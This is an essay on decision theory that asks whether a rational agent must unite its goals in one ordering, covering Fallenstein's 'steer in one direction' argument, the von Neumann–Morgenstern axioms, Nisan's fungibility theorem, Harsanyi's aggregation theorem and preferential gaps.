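# One direction or several goals: whether a responsible agent must settle on a single ordering of what it values

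## What does it mean to steer the world in one direction?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit with its beliefs and desires, and with one another. The agent may be a person or a group that deliberates and acts as a unit, such as a foundation. Nearly every agent wants more than one thing. Someone may want both to help strangers and to finish a novel, but a Saturday spent on the novel can't be spent helping strangers. Philosophers and economists disagree about what such a person must do to be rational. Some hold that the person must combine all their goals into a single ordering that ranks every way the world might go, and every gamble over those ways, from best to worst. Others hold that a person can choose well even if no single ordering unites their goals.

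Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, gives the single ordering its usual mathematical form. The agent assigns a number to each possible outcome and prefers the option whose outcomes have the highest average, weighted by probability. Benja Fallenstein defended this theory in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. It was posted on 13 December 2012 under the user name Benya (GreaterWrong, 2012).

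A reader objected in the comments that when several agents cooperate by the standard procedures, the group's ordering of two options can depend on which other options are available. Steering the world in one direction seems to require an ordering that doesn't change in this way, so a group may have no direction. If a human being is really a group of subagents that stand for different values or moral theories, a human may not have one either.

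Fallenstein shared the intuition about groups but did not think a person should be viewed that way. Fallenstein replied that people who aspire to be rational have a responsibility to "actually choose one direction" for the world and steer by it. On this view, they may weigh their goals by whatever factors they choose, but they should not list conflicting goals and then look for laws of rationality that give the one correct way to trade them off, because they should make that decision themselves.

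Wei Dai, a regular writer on the forum, did not see why responsibility was relevant. He wrote that he had a responsibility to keep his promises to others, and little else. To work out what his preferences were, or ought to be, he would try any promising approach and see whether it worked, such as bargaining theory among subagents or perhaps the methods of moral philosophers. He asked what "choose one direction" would mean as an approach he could explore.

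It is hard to judge between them without knowing what a direction is, and on that the essay is fairly exact.

### Outcomes, and who is at the rudder

Fallenstein starts from a thought experiment in which you have a genie, a very powerful AI, and must write down a formula by which it will choose among all the plans open to it. Nobody could do this in practice, but the idealization is useful in the same way as the Carnot engine, a perfect heat engine that no one can build, which helps engineers understand real ones. It also explains why decision theorists care about choices a person will never face. A finite mind cannot foresee its exact options, so it needs general principles, and these have consequences for hypothetical cases as well as actual ones.

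The formula has to rank outcomes. Fallenstein defines an outcome as a description of how the world turns out, past, present and future, that includes everything the agent ultimately cares about and leaves out the rest. For example, the atoms in the sun could be arranged in a vast number of ways that make no difference to anyone, and all of those arrangements belong to the same outcome. If two courses of action always lead to the same outcome, the agent must be indifferent between them.

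If the outcomes stay the same, the agent's ranking of two options must not depend on what else is available. Someone who picks A when only A and B are on offer cannot pick B when C is added. Cases such as Alice's make this requirement harder to accept. Alice has just decided to give Bob, who works for her, the same large bonus as last year. Then a colleague asks whether she knows anyone for a new project. Bob would love it, but she cannot spare him and does not recommend him. On reflection, she now feels that he should get a larger bonus because she could have recommended him and did not. The option of recommending him, which she rejected, has changed her ranking of the two bonuses.

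One can defend Alice's choices by including the missed opportunity in the outcome, so that "Bob gets the usual bonus" and "Bob gets the usual bonus after Alice passed him over" become different results. But if any quirk of choice can go into the description of the outcome, the rule about menus forbids nothing. Fallenstein answers that Alice may care about anything she likes, but there is a great deal she does not care about, and the theory constrains her choices there. Fallenstein also requires each of her concerns to be a wish about the world that does not depend on which agent is acting.

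The argument for that restriction uses two AIs with the same programmed preferences and the same beliefs. Alice's AI has taken over the stock markets and Carol's has seized the world's nuclear weapons. Suppose both most want the Earth to survive. Beyond that, each follows the rule "if I am able to blow up the Earth within the next month, fill the universe with paperclips; if I am not able to, fill it with staples." Carol's AI therefore works for paperclips and Alice's for staples. If an accident destroys one of them two months later, the universe fills with whatever the survivor wants, so it would be odd to say they were steering the same way. In the comments, Fallenstein compared a rule that refers to "this agent" to a function in a program, which returns a direction only once the agent is specified. A critic replied that two machines running identical code do, in one reasonable sense, steer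 the same way. Fallenstein conceded that the disagreement was about a definition, and kept the definition because it was useful.

The restriction is milder than it first appears. Alice can still want Bob to have a larger bonus if the company could have moved him and did not, or if Alice could have, as long as she specifies which. Similarly, Wei Dai, who cares about keeping promises, can replace "I keep my promises", whose meaning depends on the speaker, with "Wei Dai keeps Wei Dai's promises", which describes a feature of the world that anyone could help to bring about. It is a substantive question in ethics whether the second sentence captures everything the first meant to the person who made the promise, and the definition of a direction settles it by stipulation.

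### Lotteries and the ranking

Neither a genie nor a person knows for certain what an action will bring about. An agent therefore chooses among lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It must rank lotteries as well as outcomes, and must be indifferent between any two actions that give the same probabilities of the same outcomes. Fallenstein warns that this indifference is "not at all a mild assumption", although many textbooks build it into the definitions without comment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved the central theorem of the subject in the 1940s, took the probabilities to be objective chances, whereas many later theorists take them to be an agent's degrees of belief. Fallenstein also uses degrees of belief.

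Two conditions turn a collection of preferences into a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states them in terms of "at least as good as":

- Completeness: for any two options, A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

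Completeness allows ties but not unranked pairs of options, and many philosophers doubt that rationality requires it. Transitivity has more defenders, though it also has critics. An agent who violates it may accept a series of trades that leads back to the starting point with less money, which decision theorists call a money pump. But suppose that speed stands out when someone compares cars A and B, safety when they compare B and C, and beauty when they compare A and C. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that the three judgments then need not be transitive. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means. As in Alice's case, if the comparison really changes how the agent sees a car, the description of the option should include the change. If it does not, the car's desirability should stay the same.

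A direction is a ranking of all lotteries from best to worst that does not change with who acts or what other options are available. Fallenstein requires one more property before calling such a ranking coherent.

### Independence and the canceled bet

Suppose a stranger writes to offer you a bet on a fair coin. You get $10,000 if you bet on heads and win, $100 if you bet on tails and win, and $1 if you guess wrong. You prefer to bet on heads. But there is a 3 percent chance that the stranger has been called away, in which case the bet is off and you will probably receive a rare book worth $55 to $70 instead. You must still place your bet today. Does the possible cancellation give you any reason to change it?

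Fallenstein argues that you should bet on heads. If you knew the game was on, you would want heads, and if you knew it was off, you would not care what you had written. Your choice has no effect on whether the stranger leaves. In terms of lotteries, heads now gives a 48.5 percent chance of $10,000, a 48.5 percent chance of $1 and a 3 percent chance of the cancellation. Tails gives the same chances, but with $100 in place of the $10,000. The 3 percent chance of cancellation is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

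The general principle is the axiom of Independence. For any lotteries p, q and r, and any probability α greater than zero and at most one:

p is at least as good as q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r.

Here αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery that leads to p with probability α and otherwise to r. Abram Demski, in a summary for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, explains the axiom as a rule that replacing a worse gamble with a better one inside a larger gamble cannot make the larger gamble worth less. Fallenstein compares it to a familiar rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would raise your opinion of a plan and the other would not lower it, you should already think better of the plan.

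Independence is the most disputed of the axioms, and Fallenstein considers a well-known objection to it. A parent with one old car and two children does not mind which child gets the car, but would much rather toss a coin than simply pick. Independence implies that a coin toss between two equally good results is exactly as good as either, so the parent's preference seems irrational, which is hard to believe. In reply, Fallenstein imagines that the parent could instead ask the children's eccentric old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better, and thinks either answer equally likely. Most parents who like the coin would not like this, although the probabilities are the same. So they value something about how the decision is made, and that belongs in the description of the outcome. "I tossed a coin and the younger child got the car" is a different outcome from "I chose the younger child."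 A commenter on the essay supported this with a case where there is no one to placate. Someone who finds two equally nice shells, and has room in a bag for only one, has no reason to toss a coin.

The reply works for the parent, but it again relies on rich descriptions of outcomes, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz identifies a problem with these. The axioms cover every lottery that one could build from the outcomes, and some of those lotteries become very strange once an outcome includes the way it came about. For example, "the younger child got the car by a coin toss" would have to be a possible prize in a lottery that involves no coin. Schwarz sees no good reason to think that people have real preferences about such lotteries. People who lack them violate the axioms on a technicality, which need not lead to any bad choice. Schwarz thinks the argument for expected utility may be repairable,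 but as usually stated it moves too quickly from "you break an axiom" to "you will act badly". Answering every counterexample by enriching the outcomes widens the gap between the two.

### From a ranking to a number

The remaining axiom is Continuity. Roughly, no outcome is so terrible that an agent would refuse every tiny chance of it in return for a gain, and none is so wonderful that a tiny chance of it always outweighs everything else. If you prefer $50 to $40, for example, there must be some probability of dying today, perhaps a minute one, that you would accept to get $50 instead of a safe $40. Some critics think this proves the theory absurd. Fallenstein, following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, answers that people accept such a deal whenever they drive an extra mile to save $10. One later commenter objected that hardly anyone knows the risk of driving that mile, so the drive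 reflects habit and feeling rather than a preference about small probabilities.

Fallenstein does not think that a coherent direction must satisfy Continuity. A person who would accept no chance, however small, of infinite torture in order to save any finite number of lives might still be steering consistently. The essay adopts the axiom because it is convenient and makes little practical difference. An agent without it still has a utility function in a limited sense, but the function measures only the agent's most important concern, and lesser concerns only break ties. Exact ties ought to be rare. With three possible outcomes, the lotteries fill a triangle, and those with exactly the same expected utility lie on a single line across it. When a rough calculation shows a tie, Fallenstein argues, the agent should put any spare effort into a better estimate of the main concern before considering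 the lesser one. Saving lives would then hardly ever affect the person's choices, which is a good reason to doubt that many people would endorse such preferences on reflection.

With all four axioms in place, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem follows. If an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy Independence and Continuity, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The expected utility of a lottery L with outcomes o₁ to oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

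EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows where the numbers come from. Suppose you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If you would like a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok, the utility of Bangkok is 0.75. The starting point and the unit are arbitrary. Only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful, so we could equally put Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5.

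Utility in this sense represents which risks the agent will take for which gains. It does not directly measure how good an outcome is or how happy it would make anyone. Nor do people all maximize a utility function, even an obscure one, as one of Fallenstein's readers suggested they must. Another reader pointed out that people reverse their choice between the same two lotteries when the results are described as losses instead of gains. The theorem applies only to agents who meet its conditions, and the essay's title uses "must" as advice.

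### One ordering, many values

An agent that assigns a single number to each outcome can still value many things. Steering in one direction is compatible with both value monism, the view that there is one basic value, such as pleasure, and value pluralism, the view that there are several which do not reduce to one another. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued against people who believed they had found one simple principle from which all of morality follows, and who wanted to program it into an AI. He objected that a utility function can contain any number of terms. A mother's love for her daughter does not derive from some further goal such as complexity or evolutionary fitness, and a function that described human values faithfully would need separate terms for it and for a great many other values.

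Consider a donor who cares about two things, how many people learn to read and how many live to sixty. Write x for the additional readers and y for the additional people who reach sixty. One possible utility function is

u = x + 5y,

in which each long life counts as much as five readers. The multiplier 5 is the weight on long lives, and here it is also the exchange rate between the two goals. Plan A would bring 100 readers and 10 long lives, for a score of 150. Plan B would bring 40 readers and 25 long lives, for a score of 165, so the donor chooses B. With a weight of 3 the scores would be 130 and 115 and the donor would choose A. The two plans tie at a weight of 4. Both values are still there in the function, and neither is a means to the other.

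The exchange rate does not have to be constant. A donor may reasonably give more for the first hundred readers in a village than for the last hundred, and a curved function can represent this. A direction only rules out rates that depend on something other than the outcomes, such as the order in which offers arrive. An agent whose rates vary in that way can end up with less of both goods.

### Four conditions that look alike

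Someone who says they are "torn between two goals" could be in one of several states, and the 2012 exchange switches between these without always distinguishing them.

The donor with the function x + 5y may well feel torn, since Plan B means sixty fewer readers and the donor can regret every one of them. But the donor still has a direction in the full sense, because the weights on their many values are fixed and the regret doesn't change how they rank the plans.

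A second donor cares about the same two things but has never settled how much one is worth in terms of the other. Any weight between 3 and 5 seems reasonable to this donor, and none seems better than the rest. The donor therefore has no ranking of plans A and B, which violates completeness and is different from a tie. If the plans were tied, a slight improvement to plan A, to 110 readers, would put it ahead. It does not, because the improved plan still ranks below B at any weight above about 4.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar pair of goods, literacy for two people against survival to sixty for two others, to explain why many philosophers do not think rationality requires a ranking in every case. A common compromise, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, is that an agent may leave gaps in its ranking as long as it could fill them without violating the other axioms.

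Conflict among subagents is different because each part has a complete ranking of its own. Suppose one part of the donor puts the weight at 3 and wants plan A, while another puts it at 5 and wants plan B. If the donor moves only when both parts agree, the resulting choices look just like those of someone whose weight is unsettled between 3 and 5. The essay *Why Subagents?* builds on this equivalence and models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that acts only when every member consents. A person's behavior may therefore not reveal whether their weight is unsettled or their parts disagree. The two conditions still differ in what could happen next, because parts with definite wants can bargain, and the result may depend on what other options are available and which part has the power to act alone.

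This prompted the original question about groups. Fallenstein's example was a pair of agents, one that maximizes paperclips and one that maximizes staples. If both are almost certain from the start that the paperclip maximizer controls the universe, it will fill with paperclips, and if they are almost certain that the staple maximizer does, it will fill with staples. The direction in which the pair steers therefore depends on who holds power. Fallenstein suspected, though, that once each party's bargaining power was fixed, the group would act on a weighted sum of its members' utilities and so steer coherently. Another commenter argued for leaving the parts alone, and thought that using the theorem to show that a person must have one utility function is like using Arrow's theorem to show that a country must have a dictator. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several voters' rankings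 can satisfy a short list of attractive conditions unless one voter always gets their way. A further reply pointed out that the comparison is weak because Arrow's result covers only rankings, and methods that also use how strongly each voter feels can escape it.

Moral uncertainty differs from all of these because the person who has it believes there is something to find out. A donor might think that only one of two things counts, long lives or education, and have a credence of 0.7 that it is long lives. The 0.7 measures the donor's confidence, not how much long lives matter, and a good argument could raise it to 0.9. A donor with fixed weights may still need more facts about clinics and schools, but has no comparable question left to answer about the number 5.

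Fallenstein accepts many values with weights, provided that the agent has chosen the weights, and thinks people whose weights are unsettled should settle them. Fallenstein will analyze a group of separate agents as subagents, but does not think a person should treat their own values as rival parties and let a formula settle the dispute. The reply does not address moral uncertainty. The reader had asked about subagents that represent "different values and/or moral theories", which covers both conflicting goals and moral uncertainty, and Fallenstein answered as though the problem were only conflicting goals. Dai's response concerned what his preferences are or should be, and telling someone who does not yet know that to choose is little help.

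Fallenstein accepts the use of formulas, and the whole essay is about writing one for a genie, but objects to letting a formula supply the trade-offs. A formula should record trade-offs that the person has already made. The mathematics supports this narrow point. The functions x + 3y and x + 5y both satisfy every axiom but rank plans A and B differently, and nothing in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem favors one function over the other.

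## What does an agent lose by trading its goals at changing rates?

Suppose an agent has two goals, X and Y. On Monday it gives up 4 units of X for 1 unit of Y. On Tuesday it could get 1 unit of Y for only 2 units of X, but it refuses. If it had refused Monday's offer and accepted Tuesday's, it would have the same amount of Y and 2 more units of X.

This criticism does not depend on how much X and Y matter. Let X be new readers and Y be long lives, the two goals of the donor in the previous section. A donor who counts a long life as 5 readers should accept both offers, one who counts it as 3 should accept only Tuesday's, and one who counts it as 1 should refuse both. No weight justifies both of the agent's choices, because Monday's requires counting a long life as at least 4 readers and Tuesday's requires counting it as at most 2.

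Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a hospital budget in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His administrator, Robert, comes from a psychology experiment published in 2000, in which Robert could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants were angry at him for even considering the question, but those other needs also involve lives. In Yudkowsky's version, Robert has $100 million, a $100,000 dialysis machine would save 3 people, and $10,000 spent on teaching nurses better hygiene would save an expected 100. If Robert saves as many people as he can, his choices will fit some fixed price per life, leaving aside projects too large for the money he has left. If no price fits them, he could save more people with the same money. He doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he funds every project below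 $500,000 a life, rejects every project above $600,000 and is offered none in between, any price in that range fits his choices.

But the two trades do not prove that the agent was irrational. A donor with a curved utility function could sensibly give up 4 units of X for a village's first clinic on Monday and refuse to give up 2 units for a second clinic on Tuesday, if the donor had no way to know on Monday what trade would be offered the next day.

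The loss is a fault only if the agent could have planned for it. Suppose the agent expects one offer of a unit of Y, and thinks it is equally likely to be asked for 4 units of X or 2 in exchange. If it plans to accept only at 4, it gives up 2 units of X on average and gains half a unit of Y on average. If it plans to accept only at 2, it gains the same amount of Y on average but gives up only 1 unit of X. An agent that wants both X and Y has no reason to follow the first plan, whether its utility function is curved or straight.

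### A theorem about whole plans

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives little reason to adopt a utility function to someone whose preferences break its axioms. A child might prefer being a dinosaur to being an astronaut, an astronaut to a mermaid, and a mermaid to a dinosaur. Any utility function will contradict at least one of these preferences. Nisan (2013) looked for a reason to adopt one anyway in *A fungibility theorem*, and found it in a result that Stuart Armstrong had posted on LessWrong in 2010, in *If you don't know the name of the game*.

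The argument begins with a person who has several goals, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilization, and can measure each with a number. When only one goal is at stake, they want to maximize its expected value, but they have not decided how to trade one goal against another. A policy specifies what they will do after every sequence of observations they might make. Vᵢ(p) is the expected value of goal i under policy p.

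The theorem requires that the person can mix policies at random. For any policies p and q, and any α from 0 to 1, there must be a policy r such that, for every goal i,

Vᵢ(r) = αVᵢ(p) + (1 − α)Vᵢ(q).

Tossing a suitably biased coin today, and then following p or q for life, meets this requirement. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy is a Pareto improvement on it. The theorem is that for any Pareto-optimal policy there are weights c₁ to cₙ, none of them negative and at least one positive, such that the policy maximizes

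c₁V₁ + c₂V₂ + … + cₙVₙ.

With two goals, a graph shows why. Readers are plotted along the bottom and long lives up the side, and each policy is a point. The donor's plan A brings 100 readers and 10 long lives, and plan B brings 40 readers and 25 long lives. A fair coin toss between them brings 70 readers and 17.5 long lives on average, which is the point halfway along the straight line from A to B. Since the donor can mix any two policies, the region of achievable points is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes.

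A Pareto-optimal point lies on the edge of this region. No achievable point lies above and to the right of it, because such a point would be a Pareto improvement. The empty area above and to the right is convex too, and a straight line can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap. This line touches the achievable region at the Pareto-optimal point, and the rest of the region lies on or below the line. All points on the line have the same weighted sum of readers and long lives, with weights set by its slope. No achievable point has a higher sum, so the policy at the Pareto-optimal point maximizes it. With more than two goals, a flat surface replaces the line.

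Mixing is essential here. Suppose plan C brings 65 readers and 15 long lives. Neither A nor B is better than C on both goals, yet no weight makes C the best of the three, because a coin toss between A and B is better than C on both. C beats A only if a long life counts for more than 7 readers, and it beats B only if a long life counts for less than 2.5. If C brought 80 readers and 18 long lives, no mixture of A and B would match it on both goals, and it would have the highest score whenever a long life counted for between 2.5 and about 5.7 readers.

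Conversely, if every weight is positive, a policy that maximizes the weighted sum must be Pareto-optimal, because any Pareto improvement would raise the sum. In *Proof of fungibility theorem* (2013), Nisan notes that the list of goals has to be finite, and that a Pareto-optimal policy may not exist if the agent can always do a little better.

Nisan concluded that people who make decisions without giving fixed weights to the things they value could get more of those things without sacrificing any of them. The ratio of two weights is the rate at which a person should trade one thing for the other. An hour of a person's time, for instance, should be worth the same number of dollars in every decision.

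That conclusion depends on how the person lists their goals. One reader of the post imagined an agent that values food and water, up to 1,000 units of each, and survives for about as many days as it has units of whichever is scarcer. It can take 100 units of both, or flip a coin to get 1,000 units of one and none of the other. The gamble has an expected value of 500 units of each, so it is a Pareto improvement on the safe choice. But the agent would survive for only about a day, compared with about 100 days under the safe choice. Other readers answered that food and water are only means to survival, so the list should include survival in their place. That is a fair answer, but it means the theorem applies only when more of each goal, on average, is an improvement whatever happens to the others. The reader who gave the example doubted that one's own happiness and everyone else's meet this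 condition, since either might be worth much less without the other.

Wei Dai pointed out that a concern for fairness, like that of the parent who would rather toss a coin to decide who gets the car, may not fit either. Fallenstein's remedy of including the coin toss in the outcome would undermine the proof here, because the value of a mixture of two policies would no longer be the average of their values. Nisan proposed treating the agent and its coin as outside the world, so that the agent could have no preferences about how it decides. The theorem then holds, but not for people who have such preferences.

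### Harsanyi's theorem

A much older theorem has a similar conclusion. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked how an impartial observer's ranking of the options for a society should depend on the preferences of its members. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short proof for a finite set of outcomes. It assumes that every member satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' functions, plus a constant:

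u = c₀ + c₁u₁ + … + cₘuₘ.

To see why, suppose the group's utility function could not be written as a weighted sum of the members' functions. One could then shift probability between outcomes in a way that changed the group's expected utility but no member's. This would contradict the assumption that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. That assumption still permits negative weights, because a group that wanted the exact opposite of its members' total would also satisfy it. Excluding negative weights requires assuming that the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does.

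Hänni suggests that the "members" could be a person's future selves, or the moral theories a person is undecided between, but warns that a theory based on duties may not have preferences of the right kind. Harsanyi also assumes that the group already has a single ordering, which is a more basic problem for anyone who doubts that a person needs one. Nisan's post doesn't assume this, but its conclusion is weaker because its weights account for only one choice from one set of policies, whereas Harsanyi's determine how the group ranks every pair of lotteries.

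Amartya Sen objected that the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities in Harsanyi's sum describe a person's choices among risks, so adding them up need not amount to adding up welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* that the sum does measure welfare if an observer who ranks riskless options by total welfare could extend that ranking to lotteries without violating Harsanyi's conditions. Their argument does not show that everyone's welfare should have equal weight.

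A weighted sum can also be hard to reconcile with fairness. A commenter on AlexMennen's post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* described one agent that wants nearly all of the universe made into paperclips and another that wants it made into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 percent chance of getting its way. It seems reasonable that a joint plan should leave neither worse off than fighting would. But if the weights are unequal, the sum is highest when one agent gets everything and the other has no chance. If the weights are equal, every way of dividing the probability between them scores the same, so a fair coin toss scores no better than giving one agent the whole universe.

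Real committees sometimes overrule a unanimous view. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that the theorem still holds approximately when these violations are small. Suppose a decision maker sometimes goes against a unanimous ranking, but never by more than ε on the decision maker's own utility scale. Then some weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε/2 of the decision maker's utility for every option. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 and the decision maker never overrules the members by more than 4 points, this sum differs from the decision maker's utility by at most 2 points.

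When the violations are large, no weighted sum of the members' utilities may come close to what the decision maker wants. One of Nascimento's examples amounts to a choice between Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. One member of the group cares only about going to Amsterdam, another cares only about avoiding it, and the decision maker cares only about going to Cardiff. Any weighted sum of the members' utilities scores Bangkok and Cardiff the same. The result also assumes that the decision maker can rank every pair of lotteries, so it doesn't apply to the donor who has no ranking of plans A and B.

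### When the options change

In the comments on *A fungibility theorem*, Wei Dai objected that a rule can choose a Pareto-optimal option every time without fixed weights, because the weights that fit its choice from one set of options may not fit its choice from another. Another commenter, kilobug, made the same point. The theorem establishes that each situation has some weights that fit, but an agent with a utility function needs a single set of weights that fits every situation.

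Suppose an agent always aims for equal amounts of X and Y. On Monday it can have 20 units of X, 5 of Y, or any mixture on the line between them, so it takes 4 of each. On Tuesday it can have 12 units of X, 6 of Y, or any mixture on the line between them, and it again takes 4 of each. Each choice is Pareto-optimal for its day. But getting one more unit of Y means giving up 4 units of X on Monday and only 2 on Tuesday, so the agent's choices fit a weight on Y, relative to X, of 4 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday.

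Nisan replied that the agent should apply its rule once, to all the situations it might face. In the example, deciding day by day leaves the agent with 8 units of each goal. If it plans the two days together, it can take 6 units of Y and no X on Tuesday, when each unit of Y means giving up less X, and 8.8 units of X and 2.8 of Y on Monday. That gives it 8.8 units of each, which is better by its own standard of equal amounts, and a weight of 4 now fits both days. An agent seldom knows its future options in advance, but it may have a prior, a probability for each situation that could arise. If it can also commit to a policy, it has only one decision to make, and the theorem applies to that decision.

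In an example from Armstrong's post, two people must agree how to divide a few euros. One of them will also be offered an aircraft carrier, but they do not yet know which. If they wait to find out and then bargain by a standard rule, the one offered the carrier gets a half chance of it and the other gets a half chance of €3. Before they know who that is, each therefore has a quarter chance of the carrier and a quarter chance of €3. If they instead agree beforehand that whoever is offered the carrier keeps it, each has a half chance of the carrier, which is better for both. Armstrong concluded that people who are unsure which game they will play should fix a common measure of value at the start and then maximize it in every game.

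Fallenstein gave a similar answer in the comments on *Why you must maximize expected utility*. Suppose the paperclip maximizer and the staple maximizer are equally likely to gain control of the universe, and the winner could make 10²⁰ of the other's product but only 10¹⁰ of its own. Before they know who will win, both expect to gain from a pact that the winner will make the other's product. Fallenstein therefore expects a paperclip maximizer that wins to fill the universe with staples.

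Once it has won, though, it may have no reason to keep the pact. A commenter called Perplexed on Armstrong's post agreed that one travels farthest in a straight line, but thought that new information might show the original course to be wrong. People make agreements about fairness for practical reasons, and someone may have no reason to honor a bargain except that they made it when they were younger and knew less. Armstrong answered that idealized agents lose expected utility whenever they change their weights. He did not claim that human beings behave like such agents, or that they should.

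The disagreement about beliefs is hard to settle because the loss depends on the date from which one measures it. Nisan conceded in a note added to the post that a policy that looks like a Pareto improvement today might not have looked like one yesterday, and that it was unclear which day's beliefs to use. Dai also observed that a rule may give different weights under different priors, so the rule as a whole still does not correspond to any single weighted sum. He and Nisan agreed that an agent can behave exactly as if it maximized a weighted sum without calculating one. In that case, the theorem gives no reason to prefer calculating with weights to another method that reaches equally good results.

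If the parties disagree about the facts, their weights can shift even under a policy that they choose once and never revise. Demski describes a result of this kind, due to Andrew Critch, in *Complete Class*. The parties in effect bet their influence on their predictions, and those who predict correctly gain more. Suppose one part of a donor thinks a vaccine has an 80 percent chance of working, and another part thinks the chance is 20 percent. Each will give up influence in the case it considers unlikely in return for influence in the case it expects. Under a policy that gives them equal initial weights, the optimistic part has four times the other's weight if the vaccine works, and a quarter of it if the vaccine fails. Harsanyi's constant weights are right only for parties who have the same beliefs, and people's moral outlooks often come with factual beliefs.

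The case for a steady exchange rate is therefore strongest where an agent makes many comparable choices on much the same information, as Robert does in a year of hospital spending. It is weaker for choices made decades apart. It is also not settled that every agent without a utility function risks losses like those of Monday and Tuesday. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem proves this, and agents that leave some options unranked are an important test case.

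### Which weights?

An agent that accepts the whole argument still has to find its weights, though sometimes a rough idea of them is enough. In the thread under *A fungibility theorem*, the commenter Vaniver imagined two friends who can afford one lottery ticket between them, with a koala, a lemur and a macaw as the prizes. One friend values the three available tickets at 0.60, 0.66 and 0.64, and the other values them at 1.30, 1.24 and 1.86. The third ticket has the highest weighted sum unless the first friend's weight is more than 31 times the second's, so they can buy it without settling whose taste matters more.

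In other cases the outcome depends on the weights. The agent that took equal amounts on Monday and Tuesday ended with 8 units of each goal. With a weight of 3 on Y, it would take only X on Monday and only Y on Tuesday, and finish with 20 units of X and 6 of Y. That result is Pareto-optimal, but it is not a Pareto improvement on 8 of each, because the agent has less Y. Only a weight of exactly 4, with a suitable way of breaking Monday's tie, leaves it with at least 8 of each. So Nisan's promise of more without sacrifice holds only for particular weights, and the agent cannot identify them until it knows what is available.

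Pareto optimality is a weak test for the same reason. In an example from kilobug, an agent with ten goals has three options. Option A scores 100 on the first goal and 0 on the other nine, option B scores 99.99 on the first and 50 on the rest, and option C scores 99.98 and 45. Option A is Pareto-optimal and option C is not, since B is better than C on every goal, but most people would still choose C over A. A Pareto-optimal choice is therefore not always sensible, and a person who abandoned their ordinary judgment for a badly weighted formula could easily do worse.

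Dai thought these difficulties undercut the practical advice. A person could find acceptable weights by looking for a policy that all their values could accept, then working backward to the weights that would have selected it. But by then they have already made the decision by some other method, and the weighted sum only repeats it. Nisan agreed that the theorem does not help people work out their weights, but thought it could still correct particular habits, such as a small donor dividing gifts among several charities.

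Armstrong had encountered the same problem with two players. Each player wants µ, the weight on the second player's utility, to favor them. They could choose µ by a bargaining rule or by valuing everything in a common currency. But if they use a weighted sum to choose µ, they must first agree on the weight in that sum.

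## Must a rational agent be able to rank every pair of options?

The advice to keep a steady exchange rate applies only to an agent that has one. The donor who finds any weight between 3 and 5 reasonable has no single rate, and so violates completeness, an axiom behind both the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Harsanyi's. Either rationality requires completeness and the donor is making a mistake, or a rational person can have several goals without a single ordering that unites them.

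In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that always being able to choose between two options does not make a person's preferences complete, because the choice may be arbitrary and an arbitrary choice does not show indifference. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg need not create one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Machines may be unable to detect such gaps. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that AI agents designed as optimizers cannot tell incomparable options from equal ones, because a weighted score always produces a ranking or a tie, and a list of Pareto-optimal options can contain both incomparable and equal pairs.

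### Two jobs and a raise

Nina can join a law firm at $90,000 a year or play the clarinet in an orchestra at $50,000. After months of thought, neither career seems better to her. The firm then raises its offer to $91,000. The new offer is better than the old one, but it doesn't make law the better career. If the two careers had been equally good, the raise would have made law better, because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. So the careers were not equally good, although neither was better.

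The example of the lawyer and the clarinetist comes from Joseph Raz, and philosophers call its reasoning the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Both versions compare the options in some particular respect. The firm clearly pays better, so the puzzle arises only when Nina compares the careers with respect to everything she wants from her working life.

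The argument also assumes transitivity. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) describes someone with a sweet tooth who cannot taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but can tell one from three. If taste is all that matters to them, they are indifferent in the first two comparisons and prefer three lumps to one. Nina's judgments have the same pattern, with the orchestra in place of two lumps. The coffee drinker's ranking has no gaps, but it is not transitive.

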